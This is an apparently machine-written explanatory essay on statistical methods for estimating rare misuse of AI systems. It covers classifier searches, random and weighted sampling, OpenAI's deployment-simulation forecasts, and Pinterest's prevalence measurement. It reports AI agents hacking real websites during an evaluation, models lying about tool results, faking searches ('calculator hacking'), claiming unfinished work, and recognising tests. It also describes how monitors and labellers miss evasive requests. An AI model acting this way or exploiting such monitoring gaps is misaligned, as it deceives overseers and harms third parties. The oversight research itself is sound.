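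Sonnet 5 also marked very little, only 9 transcripts per million exchanges. The weapons classifier that Anthropic tested on ordinary traffic in December 2025 flagged 0.05% of queries, a rate that would have flagged about 66,500 of the contractors' exchanges. The comparison is rough, because one transcript can hold many exchanges and the classifier also covers chemical and nuclear topics. Still, a gap of more than fiftyfold suggests that "high risk" was a strict standard, which saves staff a lot of reading but usually lowers sensitivity.

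The two accounts differ slightly on what the search covered. The Next Web says Sonnet 5 checked every human message from the period, while ai.rud.is describes a review of "retained transcripts". If Anthropic had already deleted some transcripts, the search could not have covered them.

### Limits that need no model

Some limits on the amount of misuse hold without any assumption about classifiers or curves. If reviewers have confirmed *C* harmful cases and left *U* cases unread, then

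$$C \le \text{true number} \le C + U$$

The lower limit is the number of harmful cases if every unread case is harmless, and the upper limit is the number if every unread case is harmful. In the invented log, reviewers confirmed 159 harmful cases and left 999,500 unread, so the true number is between 159 and 999,659. For the contractors, it is between zero and nearly all of the 133 million exchanges.

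Nobody believes the upper limit, because the contractors were at work and most were presumably asking about things like recipes and spreadsheets. But rejecting it still requires an assumption, such as that Sonnet 5 would have marked at least a fair share of the exchanges if all 133 million had been harmful. That assumption is very safe, but it is difficult to get from there to a useful limit, such as 100 or 10.

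Each additional exchange that staff read narrows the range by only one. If they read 3,000 and found nothing, the upper limit would fall from 133,000,000 to 132,997,000. They could conclude far more if they chose the 3,000 at random.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of all exchanges is harmful. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To get a 95% upper limit, find the *p* at which this chance is 5%:

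$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the share were any larger, the sample would have contained at least one harmful exchange more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because −ln 0.05 is nearly 3.

| Random exchanges read, none harmful | Upper limit on the share | Upper limit for 133 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
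| 300 | 1% | 1,330,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 133,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 13,300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 133 |

At a minute each, one person could read 3,000 exchanges in 50 hours. That would be a cheap way to rule out widespread misuse, but 133,000 harmful exchanges is a lot to leave open when the subject is biological weapons. Three million exchanges would keep nearly 30 people busy for a year, and the limit would still be 133. (These figures assume that readers recognise every harmful exchange they see. If they recognise half, the limits double.)

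Another case from the same report shows how easily a sample misses rare events. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's AI agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review. A random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had a 94% chance of missing all three incidents.

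Anthropic's staff read a random sample from only one group, the marked red-teaming transcripts. They read 30 of 378 and found nothing clearly concerning, which is consistent with up to about 34 cases of real misuse in that group. These transcripts are hard to judge because a red-teamer's job is to ask for harmful things, and a person with bad intentions might write much the same messages. Anthropic concedes that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job with one of the firms. Reading a transcript may not show whether it is real misuse without some information about who wrote it.

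The rule also applies only to the unit sampled, which here is exchanges rather than people. The average contractor produced about 2,660 exchanges. If one contractor had spent all of them on weapons, they would make up one in 50,000 of the total, and a random sample of 3,000 exchanges would have a 6% chance of including any of them. To put a limit on how many people misused the system, Anthropic would have to sample people. If staff read every exchange from 3,000 randomly chosen contractors, about eight million in total, and found no misuse, they could say that at most about 50 of the 50,000 contractors had misused the system.

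### What a known sensitivity would add

Sonnet 5 did check everything, so its search could support a much tighter limit than any affordable sample, as long as Anthropic knew how sensitive it was. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds any given harmful case. If there are *K* harmful cases and the search misses them independently, it misses all of them with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*K*</sup>. After a search that finds nothing, the largest *K* consistent with the result at the 95% level is

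$$K_{\max} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

rounded down. The total amount of traffic doesn't appear in the formula. A random sample fits it too, as a search in which *r* is simply the fraction of the traffic that someone reads.

| What someone checks | Chance of finding each harmful case | Most harmful cases consistent with finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random exchanges | 0.002% | about 133,000 |
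| 3 million random exchanges | 2.3% | about 131 |
| All exchanges, with *r* = 10% | 10% | 28 |
| All exchanges, with *r* = 50% | 50% | 4 |
| All exchanges, with *r* = 90% | 90% | 1 |

Even a search that misses nine out of ten harmful cases does better than carefully reading 3 million exchanges. This strongly supports Anthropic's approach, but it also makes it more frustrating that neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is gives Sonnet 5's sensitivity on this task.

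Anthropic may already be able to estimate what share of harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 catches. Red-teamers on the platforms were deliberately writing harmful requests, and the company presumably knows which exercises concerned biology. If those exercises produced 756 transcripts that should have been marked, Sonnet 5 found half of them. If they produced 3,780, it found a tenth. Red-team prompts aren't a sample of real misuse, but an estimate based on them would be far better than having none. A cautious analysis would use the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval in the formula. If a test caught 10 of 20 known cases, the interval would run from about 27% to 73%, and at 27% the limit is 9 cases rather than 4.

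The *r* in the formula has to cover the whole process, including human review. If Sonnet 5 marks half of the harmful transcripts and staff recognise 80% of those, *r* is 40%, and the limit rises to 5. A harmful transcript also counts as a miss if Sonnet 5 marked it but staff set it aside unread as red-teaming. Later stages can discard many of the harmful transcripts that earlier stages caught. For example, in the system that monitors how Anthropic's own staff use AI agents, a second stage removes false alarms before anyone reads the results. As thezvi notes, it cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also removed most of the true positives.

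That monitoring system checks only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic, and a clean result at such a low sampling rate is weak evidence. Even if the system recognised every harmful action in its sample and found none, the formula would still allow for up to about 1,500 in that category.

The assumption of independent misses matters more than the exact value of *r*. Suppose all the harmful exchanges came from one contractor who kept using similar language, so that Sonnet 5 would mark either all of them or none. With *r* at 50%, the search would have a 50% chance of finding nothing whether the contractor sent 4 harmful messages or 4,000, so a clean search would set no upper limit on the number of harmful messages. If there were several such contractors and the search missed each one independently, the limit of 4 would apply to the number of contractors, not their messages.

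### How far Anthropic's conclusion follows

Anthropic drew a conclusion about risk, not a count, and based it on more than the search. ai.rud.is explains the reasoning about short conversations, which is that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks rather than a few exchanges.

If that is right, it also strengthens the search, because a person who sends many harmful messages is easier to catch than any one message. If Sonnet 5 caught only one harmful message in ten and its misses were independent, it would still catch at least one of 50 harmful messages from the same person 99.5% of the time.

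The length of a conversation is a poor measure of the length of a project, however, because a contractor can hold a short conversation every day for months. Contractors averaged 2,660 exchanges each, so many evidently came back often. Anthropic could check this by grouping the transcripts by contractor and looking for people who returned to the same worrying subject. thezvi also doubts the premise, arguing that someone stuck on one problem might get substantial help from a single interaction. There would be few chances to catch such a person.

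The conclusion also depends on what Anthropic believed before the search. Suppose it had thought there was a 2% chance that any contractor had seriously sought help with a weapon, and that its search had a 50% chance of finding such a person if there was one. After finding nobody, it should put the chance at about 1%. That would justify the words "very unlikely", but almost entirely because the starting figure was already low. Someone who started at 40% would end at 25% with the same search.

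Anthropic was less reassured about its own oversight, writing that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi agrees that this should be the main worry. In its previous risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has now raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

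This problem affects a prevalence estimate before the classifier's sensitivity does, because even a perfect random sample of the traffic Anthropic was thinking about in February would have contained none of these 133 million exchanges. Anthropic learned of a second problem on the same platforms through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work.

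### Clio: grouping conversations without starting from flags

Sonnet 5 needed instructions about what to look for, but Anthropic had already built a tool that doesn't. *Clio* (2024) describes the tool, in which a language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups conversations with similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts browse the groups, whose topics range from web development to dream interpretation. Because the grouping doesn't begin with flags, a kind of misuse that no classifier covers can still form its own group.

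The researchers compared Clio's ratings of how concerning each group was with the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers, and the two mostly agreed. Clio picked up some harmful conversations involving translation that the classifiers had missed. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged people discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons and job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, apparently because a CV is full of personal information.

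These examples show that the classifiers missed some misuse in ordinary traffic, and Anthropic can use them to decide where to look for more. Anthropic can't calculate the classifiers' sensitivity from them, because Clio and the classifiers may have missed many of the same conversations, as two classifiers trained on similar examples would.

Clio is also better suited to finding common misuse than rare misuse. To protect privacy, it drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. A spam operation with hundreds of accounts would still appear in the results, but Clio would either drop a single contractor's questions about pathogens or put them in a large group labelled something like "microbiology questions".

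## OpenAI's estimates from ordinary traffic compared with prompts chosen for past failures

Anthropic searched its contractors' traffic for individual harmful conversations, while OpenAI has published estimates of the share of ordinary ChatGPT traffic that some rare kinds of conversation make up. OpenAI's researchers have also compared predicting a new model's failures by replaying ordinary conversations with predicting them from prompts on which earlier models had failed. A collection of such prompts is much like a log of flags, because both contain only cases that an earlier process selected.

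### Rare conversations about distress

In its October 2025 figures on users in distress, mentioned earlier, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Like misuse, distress is hard to count because almost all traffic is about something else.

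OpenAI disclosed some of its method. It wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation, had outside mental-health experts review the definitions, and accepted some false positives so that its system would catch a useful share of real cases. It warned that the figures may change significantly and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when cases are so rare.

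OpenAI didn't disclose how many conversations it examined, how it chose them or how often its detector is wrong. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement from the same day, contains only test scores.

Suppose the 0.05% is the uncorrected share of messages that the detector flagged. If the detector catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.03% of other messages, the true share is 0.025%. If it catches half of the real cases and never flags anything else, the true share is 0.1%. OpenAI may well have corrected for such errors, but it hasn't said so.

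Estimates of the share of users are even more sensitive to false positives than estimates of the share of messages, because someone who sends many messages has many chances to trigger one. If everyone sent 50 messages a week, a detector that wrongly flagged 3 messages in 100,000 at random would flag about 0.15% of users by mistake, which is as large as the published figure for suicidal planning. The same mistakes would add only 0.003 percentage points to the share of messages flagged.

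OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations, which it chooses because they are likely to produce bad responses. For the model update it released that month, it reported results of both kinds:

| Area | Drop in bad responses on difficult test conversations | Estimated drop in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
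| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 94% | 80% |

In the first and last rows, the update looks better on the difficult conversations. That may partly be because OpenAI built those tests around cases where its existing models were giving poor answers, and almost any replacement looks like an improvement on prompts the old model failed. For example, if two equally good models each fail on a random 1% of prompts, then on the prompts the first model failed, it scores 0% and the second scores about 99%.

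### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared selected and ordinary prompts directly. They work at OpenAI and wanted to forecast, before releasing a model, how often it would misbehave afterwards. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model and pick user messages uniformly at random. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
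2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour (here GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions). The share of replies it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

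OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 cover forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others cover misconduct by the model itself, such as lying about what its tools returned.

Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad replies in the sample directly estimates the share in all eligible traffic. This method doesn't require knowing a threshold or fitting a curve.

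### Past failures as a guide to ordinary traffic

For comparison, Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Here are some results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Category | On Challenging Prompts | Forecast from ordinary conversations | Real traffic after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
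| Graphic violence | 16,900 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 2,900 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

OpenAI chose the selected prompts for their difficulty, so their rates should differ from those in ordinary traffic. No single factor converts one set of rates into the other, because the selected prompts overstate graphic violence about 1,200-fold and sexual content about 60-fold. They also make graphic violence look more than twice as common as sexual content, although sexual content is eight times as common as graphic violence in real traffic.

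The researchers therefore fitted a separate line for each category, on logarithmic scales, relating three earlier models' scores on the selected prompts to their real rates. They used these lines to predict GPT-5.4's rates, which is a bit like correcting this year's flag count with last year's error rates. This method was more accurate than the forecast from ordinary conversations in three of the nine categories where both were available, including harassment. For non-violent crime, though, it predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000 instead of 11.4, because GPT-5.4 had passed every selected prompt in that category.

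To decide whether to release a model, it may be enough to know whether a problem will get better or worse. In 13 comparable cases, a real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Estimates from ordinary conversations got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and estimates from the selected prompts did in 7 (54%).

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods disagreed in five of them. The estimates from ordinary conversations were right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model had failed any selected prompt, so the score couldn't change and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong answer. Without those three cases, the estimates from selected prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and those from ordinary conversations in 9. The ties are still a real weakness of the selected prompts, and a log would have the same weakness if the classifier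 never flagged some kind of request.

Another advantage of ordinary conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of those from traditional evaluations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations.

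### Assuming that nothing changes

A cruder forecast, that GPT-5.4's rate in each category would equal GPT-5.2's, did about as well. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat it, and the data didn't support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule penalises a forecast more the less probable it makes the observed count, so a few bad misses can outweigh many small gains.

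Three categories show what happened, again per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It was wrong about calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong.

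To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so that the mix of conversations was exactly right. Most of the largest errors remained. The main cause was therefore the simulated environment, and they suspect the problem was running the model through different software from the live product. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for anyone measuring only current traffic, because they can grade the real replies instead of simulating them.

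Most errors were also much smaller than these. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8. This comparison somewhat favors the simulation, since an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

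Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. Afterwards they found and corrected two errors, and both corrections made their method look worse. The p-value for beating the no-change assumption rose from 0.20 to 0.66, and the one for beating the selected prompts rose from 0.006 to 0.047. Because they made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the second result as confirmed.

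The earlier revision didn't always make the forecasts more accurate either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at release, gave a forecast equivalent to about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the actual rate of 63.4.

In a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. A prevalence figure can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if it came from a perfect sample.

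### Traffic that never entered the sample

A uniform sample represents only the traffic it came from. Before sampling, the researchers excluded:

- users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models;
- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that stay out of the user's history;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex;
- OpenAI's own employees;
- conversations with file attachments.

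Some of these exclusions were made for privacy and others because of technical limits, but they leave out some of the traffic most likely to contain misuse. Someone planning a crime has good reason to opt out of data sharing or use a Temporary Chat, and someone running an automated scam would probably use the API.

A larger sample doesn't correct for the excluded traffic, because it only measures the remaining traffic more precisely. Suppose such rules excluded 400,000 of the million requests in the invented log, including 700 of the 1,000 harmful ones. A perfect sample of the other 600,000 would put prevalence at 0.05%, half the true figure. If misuse were rarer in the excluded traffic, which is plausible for large business customers, the estimate would be too high. You can't tell from the sample whether the estimate is too high or too low.

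### Bad replies and bad intentions

The categories describe only what the model wrote in its last reply, so a request for bomb-making instructions that the model refused isn't counted. About 16 replies per 100,000 helped with violent crime, which could mean 16 requests that all succeeded or 1,600 requests of which 1% succeeded. The number of attempts could therefore have risen even though the rate fell from 24.9 under GPT-5.2 to 15.9 under GPT-5.4.

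OpenAI could measure attempts at misuse by having a grader read the users' messages in the same sample. That would be a fairly small change, but no grader can detect an intention that the user doesn't reveal in the text.

The graders' mistakes also affect every rate. The same grader marks the replies before and after release, so its errors partly cancel when the researchers compare the two rates. If it missed 80% of violations both times, the forecast would still look accurate. Close agreement is therefore evidence that the simulation was realistic, but not that the grader was right. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless reply in 10,000 as a violation, false positives would make up 10 of the 16 per 100,000.

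OpenAI found such mistakes behind one poor test score for GPT-5.5, which it traced to requests to translate text containing forbidden content. Its rules allow those requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports a later use of the simulation, also warns that the labels may have limited precision for rare behaviours.

That later use also shows how hard it is to keep a measurement consistent. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, a seventh of the rate for GPT-5.4 in the earlier study. The drop may not be real, because OpenAI had changed its pipeline so much in between that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

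Very rare behaviours don't appear in the sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The rule of three gives a similar upper limit of about 1 in 233,000 when no cases are found in 700,000 conversations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the resulting bias.

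OpenAI's newest results, for GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), use the simulation more narrowly. OpenAI ran it on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and reported forbidden content on challenging prompts. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Replaying may therefore not explain the whole difference, but the difference is still a reason to trust the replayed behaviour a little less.

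### Replaying public conversations instead

People outside OpenAI can't sample its traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic's researchers used to set thresholds. It contains a million conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

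Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations. They graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the rates with those in real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by about threefold on average. In a similar test on three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when using OpenAI's own recent conversations.

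That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. It is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll say the errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agent-like tasks as in the other categories. One of the six is claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. Perhaps a few very large errors dominate it. A large gap is still plausible because WildChat contains so few agent-like tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted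 of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for the misalignment categories only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

For counting misuse, the bigger problem is who contributed to WildChat. Its users knew that researchers might publish their conversations, so anyone who wanted help with a crime had an obvious reason to go elsewhere. Sheahan and Carroll's test doesn't measure this effect, because they compared rates of bad replies, not rates of harmful requests.

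## Pinterest's weighted sampling: labelling some of what was not flagged

A uniform sample of traffic, like the one OpenAI replayed through its new models, can give an unbiased estimate of misuse, but nearly all the labels go to harmless conversations. A company can learn more from the same number of labels if it samples suspicious items more often and gives each of them less weight in the estimate. Pinterest, a site where people share images, has done this daily for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

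### How Pinterest draws its daily sample

Pinterest estimates what share of each day's views went to posts that break a given policy. A post with a million views counts a million times, and a post that nobody saw doesn't count at all. Each post gets a sampling weight

$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \varepsilon)$$

where *C* is the post's number of views and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's safety classifiers. In production both exponents are 1, so the weight is roughly views times score. Of two posts with equal views, one that scores 0.9 is about 90 times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.01. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance above zero, and posts without a score get the day's median.

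The sampling program has to handle billions of views. For each post, it draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(*U*)/*w*, where *w* is the post's weight, and keeps the posts with the smallest results. A post with a large weight is likely to get a small result, but any post can be selected.

An AI model then labels each sampled post by applying the written policy to its images and text. The risk score affects only a post's chance of selection, not its label. Before Pinterest relies on a model and prompt for a policy, it compares their labels with those of its policy experts. Afterwards, people relabel a random subset of the daily samples, and Pinterest keeps retesting the model on new expert-labelled examples.

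### Why the scores cancel out

Let *y*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if request *i* is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let π<sub>i</sub> be its chance of entering the sample. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, divides each sampled case by its chance of selection:

$$\hat N = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

A harmful request with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore counts as ten. In general, a harmful request contributes 1/π<sub>i</sub> with probability π<sub>i</sub> and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is π<sub>i</sub> × 1/π<sub>i</sub> = 1. These expected contributions add up to the true number of harmful requests. This holds however bad the scores are, as long as the company knows every request's chance of selection and none is zero.

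Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz had published a version in 1943 for draws with replacement, in which the same item can come up twice. If each of *m* draws picks item *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, their estimator averages *y*/*p* over the draws:

$$\hat N = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{y_{i_k}}{p_{i_k}}, \qquad E\!\left[\frac{y}{p}\right]=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{y_i}{p_i}=\sum_i y_i$$

where *i*<sub>k</sub> is the item that draw *k* picked. Pinterest estimates the number of violating views and the total number of views this way, and divides one by the other.

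Moving the threshold doesn't bias the estimate either. Suppose a company labels every flagged request and a tenth of those just below the threshold. It then raises the threshold from 3 to 3.5, which in the invented log leaves 106 of the 159 harmful requests flagged. The count of confirmed flags would fall by a third, even though misuse hadn't changed. Each of the other 53 requests now has a one-in-ten chance of being labelled and counts as ten if it is, so together they still add 53 to the weighted estimate on average. The company only has to record the chance that applied when it drew each request.

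A deteriorating classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less informative in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the confidence intervals became 63% wider.

### What Pinterest gained

In three policy areas, samples weighted by views and score contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. AI labelling cost about 95% less than human review, and results now come daily instead of monthly or quarterly. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%. It keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't compare its estimates with other figures.

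A sample with more violations doesn't always give a more precise estimate. In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the intervals by about 46%. Raising it to 4 increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%, but made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Low-scoring items were so unlikely to be sampled that the few included had very large weights and dominated the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

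### Three groups in the invented log

In the invented log, 841 harmful requests scored below the threshold. Suppose 341 of them are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests, and the other 500 are spread over the remaining 989,500. Every request counts once here, so views don't matter. The company labels all the flagged requests, a tenth of the 10,000 and about 1% of the 989,500.

| Group | Requests | Harmful | Labelled | Each one counts as | Harmful requests found, on average | Average estimate |
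|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 159 | 500 | 1 | 159 | 159 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 341 | 1,000 | 10 | 34 | 341 |
| Lower | 989,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 99 | 5 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 11,500 | | 198 | 1,000 |

The standard error also follows from the chances of selection. A harmful request contributes 1/π to the estimate if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has a variance of (1 − π)/π. This is 0 for a flagged request, 9 for one in the middle group and about 98 for one in the lowest. If selections are treated as independent, which is nearly right, the total variance is about 341 × 9 + 500 × 98, or 52,000, and the standard error is about 230. Simple random sampling would give a standard error of about 295 with 11,500 labels, and would need about 19,000 to reach 230.

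That improvement is modest because the lowest group supplies 94% of the variance. Half of all the misuse is in that group, but the sample includes only about five cases of it, and each adds 99 to the estimate. Finding three instead of five would lower the estimate by about 200. If the company could label another 9,000 requests, finishing the middle group's labels would reduce the standard error only from 228 to 221. Labelling 9,000 more requests from the lowest group would reduce it to about 170, even though 99.95% of the requests there are harmless.

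With so few cases, the interval should be a bit lopsided. If the lowest sample contains exactly five, a 95% interval for the total runs from about 660 to 1,650, against a factor of nearly nine each way for the bell curve fitted to the flags. (If it contained none, the rule of three would still allow for about 300 harmful requests in that group.)

Unlike most of the other methods, the sample does not require the assumption that harmful requests are independent of one another. The 1,000 harmful requests could be near-copies from a single account and the standard error would be the same, because the only randomness in the calculation comes from the company's draw.

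### The evasive requests again

The bell-curve estimate included none of the extra 1,000 requests from people who had learned to get low scores. Here they would all be in the lowest group, which would then contain 1,500 harmful requests. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 15 harmful requests instead of 5, and the estimate would rise to about 2,000, with a standard error of about 390. Without the evasive requests, a sample would contain 15 or more harmful ones only about once in 4,000 tries, so the company would have good reason to think something had changed.

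This works only if the labeller recognises the evasive requests. If it recognises none of them, the sample still appears to contain five harmful requests and the estimate stays at 1,000. Because the labeller handles only about 1% of the traffic, it can spend longer on each request than the classifier can and read the whole conversation around it. But if the labeller is an AI model similar to the classifier, the same wording may well get past both.

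### Mistakes in the labels

Reweighting corrects for how the company chose its sample, but not for wrong labels. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items would overstate prevalence by 90%.

Suppose the labeller catches every harmful request in the invented log but wrongly marks one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful. The lowest sample will then contain about 10 false positives, each counted as 99 harmful requests. This raises the estimate from 1,000 to about 2,000, just as it rose when there really were another 1,000 harmful requests.

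A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 is hard to achieve. On the test set for one Pinterest policy, a majority vote of three AI labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless items. Test sets presumably contain harder cases than ordinary traffic does, but even a rate of one in 1,000, 27 times lower, would double the estimate in the invented log. On the same policy, the sensitivity of single models (the share of harmful items they caught) also varied widely, from 14 percentage points below the human reviewer's to 4 points above.

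False positives are fairly easy to remove, because people can reread everything the AI marked as harmful, about 210 requests in this example. Similarly, when Pinterest's figures jump, it sends its experts the marked posts that most influence the estimate. Misses are harder to find, because they are among the 11,000 or so requests that the AI marked as harmless.

Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, that threshold is about one false positive in 10,000 harmless items. Pinterest estimates the labeller's error rates from a random subset of the same weighted sample, because rates from a convenient test set may not apply to ordinary posts.

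A company could also have the AI label every request. Pinterest's system processes over a million items a day, so it could label the whole invented log in about a day. This would eliminate sampling error, but a labeller that wrongly marks one harmless request in 1,000 would still produce 999 false positives.

### Cost, privacy and deletion

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels a simple random sample needs when one item in 1,000 breaks the rules:

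| Margin of error, with 95% confidence | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| ±20% | 95,941 |
| ±10% | 383,762 |
| ±5% | 1,535,047 |

(The last figure can exceed the million requests in the invented log because the formula assumes that the sample is a small fraction of the traffic.) Sampling separately from groups with different scores reduces these numbers. In a test on six Reddit forums, Wei and colleagues needed 15% to 42% fewer labels for the same precision, even though they had trained their classifier on comments from a different forum. The three-group plan would reach ±20% with about 55,500 labels. At a minute each, these would take one person about 925 hours, or roughly half a year, which a large AI company can easily afford.

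Privacy may be the bigger obstacle. About 10,960 of the 11,000 unflagged requests in the smaller sample are harmless, and some of those will concern people's illnesses, marriages or legal troubles. Pinterest's problem is easier because other users can already see most of what it samples. It gives its labeller the post and some metadata but not the user's identity, restricts access to the results and deletes them after a set time. An AI company could do the same, and let people read only the requests that the AI labeller marks and a small random sample of the rest.

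Pinterest also uses these labels only for measurement, never to remove posts or punish users. That makes it easier to justify reading content that nobody flagged. But if an AI company's sample included a request from someone who seemed to be making a nerve agent, the company could hardly ignore it. It would need to decide in advance, and tell its users, which findings it would act on.

Deletion limits what a company can sample. OpenAI, for example, would have to draw and label its sample within the 30 days before its default monitoring logs expire. Requests from customers whose contracts rule out keeping or reading their prompts have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for that. If the contracts allow it, an AI labeller could read a random selection of these requests as they arrive and store only the label and the chance of selection, but nobody could check the labels afterwards.

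### What EU platforms have to report

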